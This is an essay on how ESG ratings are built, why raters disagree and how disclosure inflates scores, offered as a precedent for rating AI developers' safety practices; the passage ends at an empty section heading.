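# ESG ratings and greenwashing as precedents for AI safety ratings

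## What ESG ratings are and why money follows them

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings are scores or grades for how a company handles matters such as pollution, working conditions and the oversight of its managers, or for its exposure to risks from those matters. Investors use them to reward conduct that they cannot observe. A pension fund with shares in a thousand companies cannot inspect all their factories, so it buys scores from a rater, a specialist organisation that studies each company from outside, and moves its money towards the companies with high scores. AI safety ratings, which are published scores or grades of an AI developer's safety practices or of its models' tested safety, are a newer attempt at the same thing.

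Tying money to a rating rewards good conduct only to the extent that the rating tracks that conduct, so it matters whether a rating measures disclosure or performance. Disclosure is what a company publishes or tells a rater about its own conduct. Performance is what the company does and causes, such as emissions, injuries and broken laws. For example, a company discloses its injury rate in an annual report, while the injuries themselves are part of its performance. Some scores explicitly cover only disclosure. ISS STOXX, which sells data and indexes to investors, describes one in *E&S Disclosure QualityScore Methodology and Research Process* (2026) that uses only what companies disclose and doesn't estimate missing data. Most ESG ratings claim to capture more than disclosure. Greenwashing means giving a misleadingly good impression of environmental or wider ESG conduct, as when a chemical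 company advertises its waste policy while its plants keep leaking.

### The raters and their owners

The first ESG rater, Eiris, opened in 1983, according to *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022). The American firm Kinder, Lydenberg and Domini (KLD) followed in 1990. Their first clients were a small, specialised group, including faith-based organisations, who wanted to screen the companies they invested in.

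As this kind of investing spread, large financial data companies bought the pioneers. MSCI, which mainly compiles stock-market indexes, acquired KLD in 2010. Morningstar, which grades investment funds, bought 40% of the rater Sustainalytics in 2017 and the rest in 2020. In 2019, the credit rating companies Moody's and S&P Global bought Vigeo-Eiris (the merged successor to Eiris) and RobecoSAM, respectively. Berg and colleagues report that by 2020, 3,038 investors with more than $100 trillion in combined assets had signed a commitment to use ESG information in their decisions.

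The field has since narrowed. In July 2024, MSCI and Moody's announced a partnership under which Moody's would switch to MSCI's sustainability data (MSCI 2024). Moody's then told customers of its ESGView product that MSCI's ratings would replace its own ESG assessments from January 2025. MSCI now covers more than 17,000 issuers (companies and other bodies that sell shares or bonds), according to its *ESG Ratings* product page.

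### From a company report to a letter grade

Raters start with company filings, sustainability reports and news coverage, add data from governments and campaign groups, and sometimes send companies questionnaires. MSCI draws on more than 100 specialised datasets and monitors over 3,400 media sources a day. It also invites companies to comment at any time on the data it holds about them, through an online portal (MSCI, 2025).

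The rater then turns this material into indicators, each a number for one narrow question. *ESG Ratings* (Larcker, Pomorski and colleagues, 2022) reports 300 indicators at FTSE Russell, 630 at Refinitiv and about 1,000 data points at S&P Global.

An illustrative example from MSCI (2026) shows most of the steps in scoring a US consumer electronics company on privacy and data security. MSCI scores ten indicators from 0 to 10, including the scope of the data protection policy, the frequency of security audits and the extent of staff training. Eight earn full marks, while programmes for suppliers and measures to address data breaches earn 5 each. Six indicators carry a weight of 11.7% each and four carry 7.5% each, which gives a weighted score of 9.0. MSCI then subtracts 1.3 points for controversies, meaning reported incidents or allegations, which leaves a "management score" of 7.7.

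All ten indicators concern policies, programmes and arrangements, and MSCI gets its information about such practices from public disclosures. None of the indicators measures how many customers had their data leaked. In this example, a leak would lower the score only through the deduction for controversies.

The management score meets a second number, exposure, which stands for how much risk the company's lines of business and locations bring with them. Here it is 8.5 out of 10. The formula in MSCI's *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024) fits the figures:

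issue score = 7 − (max(exposure, 2) − management), kept between 0 and 10

So the company gets 7 − (8.5 − 7.7) = 6.2. A company whose management matches its exposure gets 7, and one in a riskier business has to do more to get the same score. The "2" in the formula sets a minimum exposure score, so a company that faces no risk and does nothing scores 5 instead of 7.

Under its 2024 methodology, MSCI scores each company on two to seven environmental and social issues, each typically worth 5% to 30% of the rating, and on governance, which is worth at least 33%. It then rescales the weighted average of these scores against benchmarks for the company's industry. The resulting 0–10 scale is divided into seven equal bands, from CCC at the bottom to AAA at the top.

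Because of the rescaling, the same weighted average can earn different grades in different industries. Assuming a straight-line rescaling, a hypothetical company with a weighted average of 5.6 would score 6.5, an A, in an industry whose benchmarks run from 3 to 7, but 4.0, a BB, in one whose benchmarks run from 4 to 8. That is a difference of two grades. Committees can also modify a score in certain predefined cases.

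Raters make choices at every step, including how to score a company that doesn't disclose data. Under its 2024 methodology, MSCI gave a company that published no injury figures 3 out of 10 on that indicator, whereas Larcker and colleagues report that FTSE Russell assumes the worst. The final scales also differ. ISS grades from A+ to D−, and several raters use 1 to 100, where 100 means excellent quality at one firm and extreme risk at another.

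Raters also revise their choices. MSCI's *ESG Ratings Model History* (2026) dates the current model, version 5.0, to 23 March 2026. Version 5.0 changed how MSCI scores environmental targets, controversies, and quantitative data such as emissions and injuries. It also added a small buffer around each letter threshold so that companies near a threshold do not flip between letters. Before the switch, MSCI expected about 37% of issuers to receive a different letter, about 26 percentage points because of the new model and the rest because of newer data.

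### Who pays, and what depends on the score

The basic business model of ESG ratings is that the investors who use them pay for them, but the raters' parent companies have other income too. MSCI builds some of its indexes from its ESG ratings and earns fees based on the assets in funds that track its indexes, so it gains when money flows into those funds. In the closing notice of its model history, MSCI acknowledges that the companies it rates may buy research or other products from its affiliates, and says it has taken steps to limit conflicts of interest. Larcker and colleagues raise a related concern that selling consulting to rated companies may compromise the independence of the ratings.

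A company's most direct reward for a good rating is inclusion in a fund. Many fund managers choose or exclude shares by rating, and index providers do so by rule. Larcker and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of investment professionals used outside ESG ratings in their process. The survey covered only 130 people, so the exact figure is unreliable, but there is little dispute that the practice is common. If enough investors prefer highly rated shares, their price should rise, allowing the company to raise money more cheaply.

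Lenders also reward good ESG ratings. In a sustainability-linked loan, the interest rate changes with the borrower's ESG rating or its performance against agreed ESG targets, so a better rating can save the borrower money during the loan. Boards have also tied part of executives' bonuses to ESG measures. Berg and colleagues warn that a chief executive can then work towards one rater's score and neglect important matters that the score leaves out. There is a separate empirical literature on whether funds, loans and bonuses changed what companies do.

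### Risk to the company, or effect on the world

People use "ESG rating" for two different measurements. An impact rating measures a company's effect on the world, including its workers, its neighbours and the climate. A risk rating measures how far environmental and social problems threaten the company's profits. Larcker and colleagues observe that the two can conflict, because a company may reduce harm at its shareholders' expense. They also find that most individual investors probably have impact in mind, while most raters sell risk ratings.

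MSCI is open about which kind of rating it sells. In its official definitions, MSCI (2026) awards an A for strong management of ESG risks and opportunities "in comparison to global industry peers". But in a 2021 *Bloomberg Businessweek* interview that Larcker and colleagues quote, MSCI's chief executive conceded that ordinary investors in ESG funds do not know that the ratings measure risk to the company: "No, they for sure don't understand that."

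A hypothetical cement maker shows how far the two measurements can differ. Suppose its carbon exposure is 9 out of 10, because making cement releases a lot of carbon dioxide. It sets targets, makes a board committee responsible for them, runs somewhat cleaner kilns than its rivals and earns a management score of 9. By MSCI's 2024 formula, its carbon score is 7 − (9 − 9) = 7. A rival with the same exposure and a management score of 5 gets 3. If the two companies are otherwise alike, the first will rank well above the second. Because MSCI grades cement makers only against others in their industry, the first may well receive one of the top ratings while emitting millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A software company that emits a tiny fraction as much can have a worse rating, because MSCI compares it with other software companies.

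Nobody has lied in this example. The rating is useful to an investor who wants to know which cement maker would suffer least from a carbon tax, but it is of little use to one who wants less carbon in the air. That investor may have bought shares in a large polluter, believing that it pollutes little.

In practice, risk ratings also partly reflect impact. MSCI selects the issues for each industry by how much harm the industry does, and emissions data feed into the management score. But MSCI typically adds an issue such as carbon only where an industry's average exposure is in roughly the top fifth of all industries. In other industries, a company can pollute more than its peers without any effect on its letter rating, unless MSCI adds the issue for that company specifically.

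### How credit ratings differ

MSCI's letter ratings can mislead because they look like credit ratings but are harder to check. A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to default, or fail to repay a debt as agreed. Default is a single, fairly clear event, so anyone can judge a credit rater by counting how many of its highly rated borrowers defaulted over ten years. There is no comparable event for judging ratings of ESG quality. The makers of risk ratings could test their scores against later fines, lawsuits or losses, but Larcker and colleagues found that raters rarely offer systematic evidence for their claims.

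Credit raters also work from better information. Financial reporting standards have had a century to mature, while ESG reporting standards compete with one another, and many are voluntary or apply in only one country. Berg and colleagues use these differences in definition and reporting to explain why ESG raters agree much less than credit raters do. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while ratings from the six ESG raters in their study had an average correlation of 0.54.

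Companies pay for their own credit ratings, so they can shop around for the agency that will give them the most favorable rating. Investors pay for ESG ratings, which removes that temptation, yet ESG raters disagree far more than credit rating agencies do. Having the user pay may well be a good idea, but it evidently doesn't make up for patchy data and a vague definition of what is being rated.

### Why the comparison with AI developers is worth making

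An AI developer's safety effort is also hard to judge from outside. Outsiders can read its safety framework, the published policy on how it will identify and limit severe risks from its models, and they can try the models it releases. They usually cannot see how much staff time went into safety testing, which worrying results managers set aside, or whether internal safeguards work as the policy describes. An investor or government that wanted to reward careful developers would face roughly the same problem as the pension fund, and would also be tempted to rely on ratings.

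AI safety ratings also resemble ESG ratings more than credit ratings in the ways that seem to matter most. No agreed event, like a default, would settle which developer was safe, and nobody wants to wait for the worst outcomes to check a grade. Developers still decide much of what they publish. AI models are easier to check in one respect, because an outside tester can run a model directly, while most ESG analysts cannot do the same with a factory. If money came to depend on the ratings, a developer could attract it by making its models safer or by improving what the rater sees. Companies have long faced that choice with ESG ratings, and their responses are well studied.

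## Why raters disagree about the same company

A reward tied to an ESG rating goes to different companies depending on whose rating the payer uses. Rating divergence, or disagreement between raters about the same company at the same time, is large, and most of it comes from how raters measure things. The most detailed evidence is in *Aggregate Confusion*, for which Berg and colleagues obtained the final ratings and underlying indicators from six raters: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. They chose 2014 as their main year because it had the most companies rated by all six (924), and repeated the analysis on 2017 data without KLD.

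### How far apart the ratings are

Correlations between pairs of these raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with Sustainalytics and Moody's agreeing most. The average correlation was 0.53 on environmental matters, 0.42 on social matters and 0.30 on governance. The low governance figure is surprising, since many facts about how a company runs its board are public.

Berg and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a single measure of agreement among any number of raters, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The six ESG raters scored 0.55. Researchers usually want at least 0.8, and treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

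Different raters' ESG scores tend to be positively correlated, so a company that one rater scores highly usually doesn't get a very low score from the others. But a company could be in the top 10% at Sustainalytics and below average at another rater. This makes it hard for anyone who wants to reward the leaders to tell them from average companies.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Chatterji and colleagues (2016) had shown that raters disagreed about both what to measure and how to measure it. According to Berg and colleagues, Chatterji's team had only a small part of the raters' indicators, so they could not determine how much each kind of disagreement mattered.

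Berg and colleagues sorted the full set of 709 indicators into 64 categories by what each was supposed to capture, because each rater organises its indicators differently. They created a category whenever at least two raters had an indicator for the same matter. The water category, for example, includes Refinitiv's indicator for water recycling, Sustainalytics' for water management programmes and MSCI's for the management of water stress. A rater's score for a company in a category is the average of the company's scores on that rater's indicators in the category.

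Scope divergence arises because raters cover different topics. Only ten of the 64 categories, including biodiversity, health and safety, and supply chains, appeared in all six ratings. Only three raters considered taxes.

Measurement divergence arises when raters measure the same thing in different ways. One rater might judge labour practices by staff turnover, and another by the number of labour court cases. A company with low turnover but many court cases would then score well with the first rater and badly with the second. Correlations between raters' scores averaged 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy. On lobbying, the scores from Sustainalytics and Moody's were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

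Raters disagreed even about facts that should be easy to look up. The correlation between their scores was 0.59 for whether the same person is both chief executive and chair of the board, and 0.92 for membership of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary pledge on responsible business.

Weight divergence arises because raters give the same matter different importance. Berg and colleagues estimated each rater's weights by finding the combination of category scores that best reproduced its ratings. The estimated weights accounted for 90% to 99% of the variation in ratings at five raters and 79% at MSCI, which uses different weights for different industries. KLD put the most weight on climate risk management, product safety and executive pay. None of these was in Moody's top three, which were diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. Environmental fines had an estimated weight of zero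 at every rater that tracked them, even though they are one of the few categories that record what a company actually did.

### Splitting the gap between two ratings

To separate the three sources, Berg and colleagues split the difference between two ratings of the same company into three parts that add up exactly:

gap = A's rating − B's rating = scope + measurement + weight

scope = (A's score × A's weight, for matters only A covers) − (B's score × B's weight, for matters only B covers)

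measurement = (A's score − B's score) × common weight, for matters both cover

weight = A's score × (A's weight − common weight) − B's score × (B's weight − common weight), for matters both cover

With more than one matter, each part is a sum over all the relevant matters. Berg and colleagues estimate the common weight, which is a compromise between the two raters' weights, by fitting both raters' ratings at once. They can then calculate how far apart the ratings would be if the raters agreed on importance and differed only in their scores.

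Suppose raters A and B both score a company's labour practices on a scale where 0 is average. A gives 0.8 and B gives 0.2. Labour has a weight of 0.6 in A's rating and 0.4 in B's, and the common weight is 0.5. Only B scores lobbying, giving the company −0.5 with a weight of 0.4.

A's rating is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, comfortably above average. B's is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.12, slightly below average. The gap of 0.60 splits as follows:

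- Measurement: (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.30
- Scope: 0 − (−0.5 × 0.4) = 0.20
- Weight: 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.5) − 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.5) = 0.10

Half the gap in this example comes from the raters' different views of the company's labour practices. If B dropped lobbying from its rating and both raters adopted the common weight, their scores would still be 0.30 apart.

To get from one company to all 924, Berg and colleagues looked at how the gap varies between companies. A source's share of the divergence is its covariance with the gap, divided by the variance of the gap:

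share of measurement = Cov(gap, measurement) / Var(gap)

The formula for scope and weight is the same. A source has a large share if companies with large gaps also tend to have large differences from that source, in the same direction. The three shares add up to 100%, but a share can be negative when one source tends to cancel out the others. This table gives the results for some of the 15 pairs of raters, with rounded figures:

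| Pair of raters | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
| S&P Global and MSCI | 59% | 52% | −10% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| Moody's ESG and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |

KLD and MSCI are an unusual pair because MSCI owned both ratings and probably used much of the same data for them. The two ratings measured things similarly but covered different issues. MSCI's exposure scores also count as scope because no other rater has an equivalent. Those scores work much like weights that vary from company to company, so part of the 38% attributed to scope is arguably disagreement about importance. Averaging only the ten pairs without MSCI gives 67% for measurement, 23% for scope and 10% for weight.

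These results imply that getting raters to agree on how much weight each topic deserves would remove very little of the divergence. Agreeing on which topics to cover would help more, but raters would still give the same company very different scores on the same topic.

The exact percentages depend on how one sorts the indicators. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, they would have attributed all of the divergence to scope, because no two raters would have had any indicators in common. When they used 26 broader categories from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, which writes disclosure standards, measurement's share rose to 60%. An alternative method based on regressions made scope as important as measurement. Weight was minor under both methods, and measurement was still the largest source in the 2017 data. The small role of weight therefore seems solid,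 but the split between measurement and scope is less certain.

### The rater effect

Some of the measurement divergence follows a pattern. A rater that scores a company highly in one category tends to score it highly in others too. Berg and colleagues call this the rater effect, and psychologists call it the halo effect.

A well-run company might deserve high scores in many categories, so such scores don't prove that anything is wrong. Berg and colleagues therefore measured how much of the variation in category scores they could explain with different information. The company's identity explained 22%. Adding the category, and so how the company tended to score in that category, raised this to 47%. Adding which rater had scored the company raised it to 62%. The extra 15 percentage points are the rater effect, which reflects one rater being more generous to a company than other raters are,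 across many categories.

One plausible explanation is that raters assign analysts to companies instead of topics, so an analyst who is impressed by a company's labour record may also read its water policy charitably. Another came up in Berg and colleagues' conversations with S&P Global. Some raters won't give a company a good score on an indicator if it left the corresponding question blank, however well it actually behaves. A company that skips many questions will then get low scores from that rater in many categories. The researchers could not determine which explanation is right.

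A long list of indicators contains less independent evidence than it seems to. At S&P Global, 10% of the categories were enough to explain 75% of the overall rating.

### What disagreement does to a prize

Suppose a government gives cheap loans to the quarter of companies with the best ESG ratings. Out of 924 companies, each rater would pick 231. If two raters' scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.54, only about 116 of those 231 companies, or 50%, would be picked by both. If the scores were unrelated, about 58 would be.

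About 22% of the companies in one rater's top quarter would be below average according to the other rater, and 6% would be in the other rater's bottom quarter. The two raters would share 42% of their top-quarter companies at the lowest correlation in the study, 0.38, and 61% at the highest, 0.71. At the correlation of 0.99 found for credit ratings, they would share 93%.

If the government uses two raters, it has to choose between rewarding too few companies and rewarding too many. If it requires a company to be in the top quarter at both, fewer than 13% qualify, and many good companies probably miss out. If it accepts a top-quarter rating from either, 37% qualify for a prize meant for 25%, and companies can cite whichever rater scores them higher. A government that paid AI developers according to their safety ratings would have the same problem if the raters disagreed this much.

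Disagreement also weakens the incentive to behave well. A company that spends money on safer factories can't be sure the rater that matters will notice, so Berg and colleagues expect companies to invest less in improvements. A theoretical model in *Fund Competition under Conflicting ESG Rating Methodologies* (2026) gives a similar result for investment funds. As raters disagree more, a fund gains less from effort that all of them value and more from effort aimed at one rater.

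### Whether more disclosure brings agreement

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019) found in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* that ESG raters disagree more about companies that disclose more. More disclosure could reduce disagreement if raters disagreed because they lacked information, and it seems to do so for credit ratings, where agencies disagree more about companies that reveal little.

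One study compared the ratings that MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics gave 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016. It measured disclosure with a Bloomberg score for how much ESG information each company published. The raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, and their disagreement about a given company tended to grow as it disclosed more.

Disclosure itself might not cause the disagreement. Growing companies, for example, could both publish more and become harder to judge. So Christensen and colleagues also looked at countries and stock exchanges that made ESG disclosure mandatory at different times. After a mandate, disagreement about the affected companies rose compared with companies with no new mandate.

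Their explanation is that raters without data use similar rules of thumb. They may treat silence on an important issue as a bad sign and assume average performance on a minor one. Once a company publishes its injury rate, each rater has to decide for itself whether that rate is good. On this account, the earlier agreement was weak evidence of the company's performance, because the raters were all making the same guess.

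Christensen and colleagues found that environmental and social ratings drove the effect, and they suggest this is because people have a more settled idea of good governance. That explanation is hard to reconcile with *Aggregate Confusion*, which found that raters agreed least about governance. Both results can be true, since *Aggregate Confusion* measured the level of disagreement and Christensen and colleagues measured how it changes with disclosure. But if raters shared an idea of good governance, one would expect their governance ratings to have a correlation higher than 0.30.

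Christensen and colleagues also found that raters disagreed most about companies with the lowest average ratings, less about those with the highest, and least about those in the middle. This makes the prize problem worse, because rewards usually go to the top-rated companies. The calculation for the top quarter assumed equal disagreement at every rating level, so two real raters might pick even fewer of the same winners than calculated.

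In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Can Corporate ESG Reports Clear Up ESG Ratings Confusion?*, Kimbrough, Wang, Wei and Zhang report a more encouraging result for the United States. Raters disagreed less about companies that voluntarily issued ESG reports. Disagreement was lower when the reports were longer and higher when their tone was more positive. The link between reporting and agreement was stronger when an outside firm had checked the report, especially an accounting firm. Raters also agreed more about companies that made fuller use of the Global Reporting Initiative's standards, a common template for such reports.

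Christensen and colleagues measured how much ESG information companies in many countries disclosed, and part of their evidence comes from companies that were required to disclose it. Kimbrough and colleagues measured whether American companies chose to issue a report, and what the reports were like. Companies that volunteer a long, audited report may be easier to rate for other reasons, such as having better records. The mandates are therefore better evidence for what would happen if a government only required more disclosure. The American results suggest that the outcome could be different if the government also required a common format and outside checks, but they don't prove it.

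Neither study shows that raters became more accurate. Raters could agree because they all believed the same flattering report, which is a serious possibility if scores follow disclosure more closely than performance.

### The case for living with disagreement

Some disagreement is useful. An investor who cares mainly about climate change and one who cares mainly about child labour need different ratings, and forcing raters to agree would leave at least one of these investors worse off. *The Market for ESG Ratings*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that when investors care about several topics, competing raters may all cover the same ones, even though they would produce more information in total if each specialised. Specialised raters' scores might correlate weakly simply because each rater has different information.

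This defence works well for differences in scope and weight, but those account for less than half of the divergence. It's harder to defend raters who give a company very different scores on the same topic. Some of those differences are also reasonable. One rater may judge how a company treats its workers by staff turnover and another by lawsuits, and both measures are informative. But raters also disagree about who chairs the board, and a difference in values can't explain that.

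A second defence is that ratings can be noisy and still be informative. *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) treats each rating as a mixture of a company's true ESG performance and noise, and estimates that noise makes up more than 60% of the score. Noise makes any relationship in the data look weaker than it is, so to correct for it, the paper predicts one rater's scores from those of up to seven others, which keeps only what the raters have in common. When these predictions replaced the original scores, the estimated relationship between ESG scores and stock returns more than doubled and became statistically significant.

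If noise is independent across raters, averaging their ratings is an easy way to reduce it. For example, if noise made up 60% of the variance of each rating, it would make up only 20% of the variance of an average of six, because the raters' errors partly cancel out while the signal doesn't. Anyone who wants to pay companies based on their ratings should therefore probably use an average.

But averaging can't remove errors that raters share. If a company exaggerates its achievements and every rater believes it, the exaggeration ends up in what Berg, Jay and colleagues would count as signal. Their test used stock returns, so it shows that the common part of the ratings is related to how shares perform, not that companies with high ratings pollute less or treat their workers better.

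Berg, Jay and colleagues nonetheless argue against forcing raters to use one standard method. A fixed method would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate and give raters no reason to look for a better one. They also argue that no single set of weights can represent everyone's values. Suppose three investors rank three issues as follows:

- Investor 1: climate, labour, corruption
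- Investor 2: labour, corruption, climate
- Investor 3: corruption, climate, labour

If a majority puts climate above labour, a majority puts labour above corruption, and a majority puts corruption above climate, voting produces no consistent ranking. This is Condorcet's paradox, from the 18th century. A regulator could avoid it by averaging the weights people want instead of holding votes between pairs of issues, which makes the paradox a weaker objection to standard ratings. The averaged weights would give a consistent ranking, but they might suit hardly anyone.

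Their objection to weighted averages seems stronger to me than the voting paradox.

Most ratings let a company offset a bad score on one issue with a good score on another. For example, a company that scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of LGBTQ+ employees averages 40. It could keep that average by treating women worse and LGBTQ+ employees slightly better, a trade most people would find unacceptable. Requiring all raters to use a single formula of this kind would give that trade official approval.

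They want regulators to standardise the information that companies publish. They also want raters to have to explain their methods and sort their scores into the same categories, so that customers can compare them. Raters would still disagree, but over opinions instead of facts. However, disclosure mandates have increased disagreement, so merely getting companies to report more would probably not be enough. The proposal depends on companies reporting the same things in the same way.

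### Whether raters have converged since

There is little sign that ESG ratings have converged. The International Capital Market Association, a trade body for bond markets, reports in *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products* (2026) that correlations between providers are typically low. Quotb (2025), in *ESG Ratings Disagreement and Trading Behaviour*, gives an average correlation of 0.46 and describes disagreement as increasing, but both claims rest on studies published in 2021 and 2022. Newer data come from a student thesis, *ESG Rating Divergence and their Predictive Power for Carbon Emissions*, which found significant divergence among ratings of 478 large European companies as of February 2025. None of the three divides the disagreement into scope, measurement and weight, so the figures of 38%, 56% and 6% describe only 2014.

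Raters can also disagree because many of them grade companies against others in the same industry but define industries differently. A company that makes both cars and batteries, for instance, might get a higher environmental score when compared with carmakers than when compared with battery makers. *Peer Groups Matter* (2026) argues that these definitions produce systematic differences between the ratings of whole industries.

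Two scores from the same rater can lead to different conclusions. *Beyond Marginal Risk* (Hu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large American companies with good ESG scores hold up better when the market falls. It compared MSCI's weighted average score with its industry-adjusted version for the same companies in the same months, and the answer depended on which score was used. The difference was modest, and Hu, Yi and colleagues describe the result as exploratory.

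In the 2014 data, Moody's and MSCI's ESG ratings often conflicted. Moody's has since switched to MSCI's ratings, which leaves one fewer independent opinion. Ratings bought from the two companies today agree because both come from MSCI.

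## How published policies came to count as good conduct

Averaging ESG ratings doesn't remove mistakes that raters share. The best-documented candidate for a shared mistake is giving companies credit for disclosure. A company that publishes more tends to score higher, even if its performance stays the same.

### How a document becomes points

Some indicators in an ESG rating require a number, such as injuries per million hours worked. Many others only record whether the company has a policy or programme, and a published document is enough to earn the points. All ten indicators in MSCI's privacy example were of this second kind. A company can score higher on an anti-corruption indicator as soon as it adopts a policy, whether or not its sales staff stop paying bribes.

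A published policy is some evidence of good conduct, since a company with a whistleblower policy may well treat whistleblowers better than a company without one. But policies take little effort to write, so a company that intends to change nothing can publish one too. An AI safety rater that gave points for a published safety framework would face the same problem.

The rater also has to decide what to do when it finds no answer. According to Larcker and colleagues, it can estimate the missing figure statistically, assign a fixed score, or leave the indicator out, which makes companies hard to compare.

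Suppose three companies have injury records that would earn 2, 5 and 8 out of 10 if they published them. The table shows how much publishing would change each company's score on this indicator, depending on the fixed score the rater gives companies that don't publish.

| Score for silence | Poor record (2) | Average record (5) | Good record (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the worst) | +2 | +5 | +8 |
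| 3 (MSCI's 2024 rule for injuries) | −1 | +2 | +5 |
| 5 (the average) | −3 | 0 | +3 |

If a rater assumes the worst about anything a company doesn't publish, as FTSE Russell does, even a company with a poor record gains by publishing. This encourages transparency, but it also lets a company raise its score a lot without changing anything in its factories. If the rater assumes average performance instead, companies with poor records do better by not publishing, and they get higher scores than they deserve.

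Real ratings appear to respond to disclosure in this way. The investment firm D. E. Shaw (2022) found that the aggregate MSCI score for companies in the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, rose by 18% between January 2015 and December 2021. According to Larcker and colleagues' summary of the results, companies that disclosed more, for example by publishing their carbon emissions, were significantly more likely to be upgraded afterwards, although their performance hadn't necessarily improved. Some may have improved, since a company has more reason to start publishing its emissions once they begin to fall.

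### Why large companies score higher

Writing policies and answering questionnaires takes staff, and the cost doesn't grow in proportion to the company's size. If a reporting team costs $1 million a year, a company with revenue of $100 million spends 1% of it on the team, while one with revenue of $100 billion spends 0.001%. One would therefore expect large companies to disclose more and score better.

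*Evaluating ESG performance* (Gómez Martínez, 2024) found a significant positive relationship between company size and ESG scores among 4,525 American companies. This alone doesn't show that raters are biased towards large companies, because large companies can also afford cleaner equipment and better safety training. Larcker and colleagues mention both explanations and don't choose between them.

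*The influence of firm size on ESG score controlling for ratings agency* (Gregory, 2024) found that larger companies scored higher at every rater examined, but much more so at some than at others. Within the same sector, the relationship between size and score was often no longer significant. Part of the overall pattern may therefore come from large companies being concentrated in sectors that raters score generously. If large companies scored higher only because they had more reporting staff, we would expect them to have an advantage within sectors too.

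A small company with a good safety record but nobody to document it is still at a disadvantage if the rater gives low scores for missing disclosures. It must either pay for the paperwork or accept a lower score than its record deserves.

### What ESG funds bought

Testing whether high scores go with good conduct requires a measure of conduct that doesn't come from the companies themselves. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022), in *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?*, used official records of lawbreaking. They compared 147 American mutual funds that described themselves as ESG funds with 2,428 other funds that the same managers ran in the same years, between 2010 and 2018, so the results don't merely reflect differences between managers.

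The records came from Violation Tracker, a database in which the non-profit Good Jobs First records penalties imposed by more than 50 federal agencies. For each fund, Raghunandan and Rajgopal calculated the share of its money invested in companies with at least one violation that year. They then compared the shares for ESG funds and other funds, adjusting for each fund's age, size, returns and industry mix.

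| Type of violation | Average share, all funds | Difference for ESG funds |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 50.5% | +2.6 points |
| Labour | 36.9% | +3.8 points |
| Environmental | 15.1% | +1.3 points (not significant) |
| Consumer protection | 13.1% | −2.3 points |

ESG funds held more companies that had broken labour laws, such as those on wages and workplace safety, than other funds did. They didn't hold significantly more companies with environmental violations, but their companies' environmental penalties were roughly twice as high. Their companies had a better record on consumer protection, and total penalties did not differ significantly.

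These differences are modest, and company size could explain some of them. Raghunandan and Rajgopal adjusted for the size of each fund but not for the size of the companies in it. A company with 200,000 workers is more likely to have at least one labour violation in a year than a company with 2,000. If ESG funds favour large companies because those have higher scores, they will tend to hold more violators. But size does not easily explain the consumer protection result, and nothing in the table suggests that ESG funds picked companies that were better at obeying the law in general.

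The results for carbon emissions were similar. ESG funds put about 9 percentage points more of their money into companies that voluntarily published their direct emissions. But the companies these funds held did not have lower direct emissions, in total or per dollar of revenue. Their indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers, were about 14% above average per dollar of revenue. The emissions figures are imprecise because only 20% of the North American companies in the database published their own, and the data provider estimated many of the others.

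ESG funds did, however, hold companies with higher ESG scores. To explain how the same companies could have higher scores and more violations, Raghunandan and Rajgopal tested what affected the scores of two raters, KLD and Asset4 (a Thomson Reuters product that later became part of Refinitiv), using roughly 9,000 annual scores from each. They measured how much each company disclosed with Bloomberg's disclosure score, which does not depend on whether the content is good or bad.

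When a company's disclosure score rose by 10 points, its Asset4 score rose by about 3.5 points. Publishing its direct emissions added another 3.9 points. KLD's scores also rose with disclosure, though the evidence was weaker. Larger penalties for breaking the law had no detectable effect on either rater's scores, and neither rater gave lower scores to companies with higher emissions.

This test compares each company with itself in other years. A company's score tended to rise when it published more and didn't noticeably fall when it paid larger penalties. The test can't show whether companies that have broken the law for decades score lower than companies that never have, because it leaves out permanent differences between companies.

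### What earned an upgrade from MSCI

Bloomberg's *How to Get an ESG Rating Upgrade* lists the reasons MSCI gave for 155 upgrades of S&P 500 companies between January 2020 and June 2021. Companies earned upgrades partly for adopting a business ethics policy, surveying their employees every year, or creating a board committee on ESG. Setting an emissions target also counted, even if the target left out indirect emissions.

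MSCI named an actual cut in total emissions as a key reason for only one of the 155 upgrades. Environmental issues made up 26% of the reasons it gave, and most of those concerned whether a company had enough water to run its own plants, rather than how the company affected the water supply of people living nearby.

According to Bloomberg's *Banks Get ESG Upgrades Despite Fossil Fuel Financing*, MSCI upgraded Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley for environmental reasons within a two-year period, although the three had arranged $74 billion of loans for fossil-fuel companies. One way a bank could earn an upgrade was to offer green bonds, which raise money for environmental projects.

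Some items on the list are changes in performance rather than paperwork, such as reducing staff turnover, removing toxic chemicals from products and improving product quality. The list includes any reason that MSCI gave at least once, so it doesn't show how often a policy alone was enough. The reporters also examined only upgrades, and MSCI might punish bad conduct mainly through downgrades. Bloomberg's parent company sells its own ESG ratings, so Bloomberg is criticising a competitor.

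The figure of one in 155 is still hard to dismiss. Some of these companies may have cut their emissions without MSCI mentioning it, but if so, the cuts mattered less to MSCI than the policies it mentioned.

### Measuring the gap between talk and emissions

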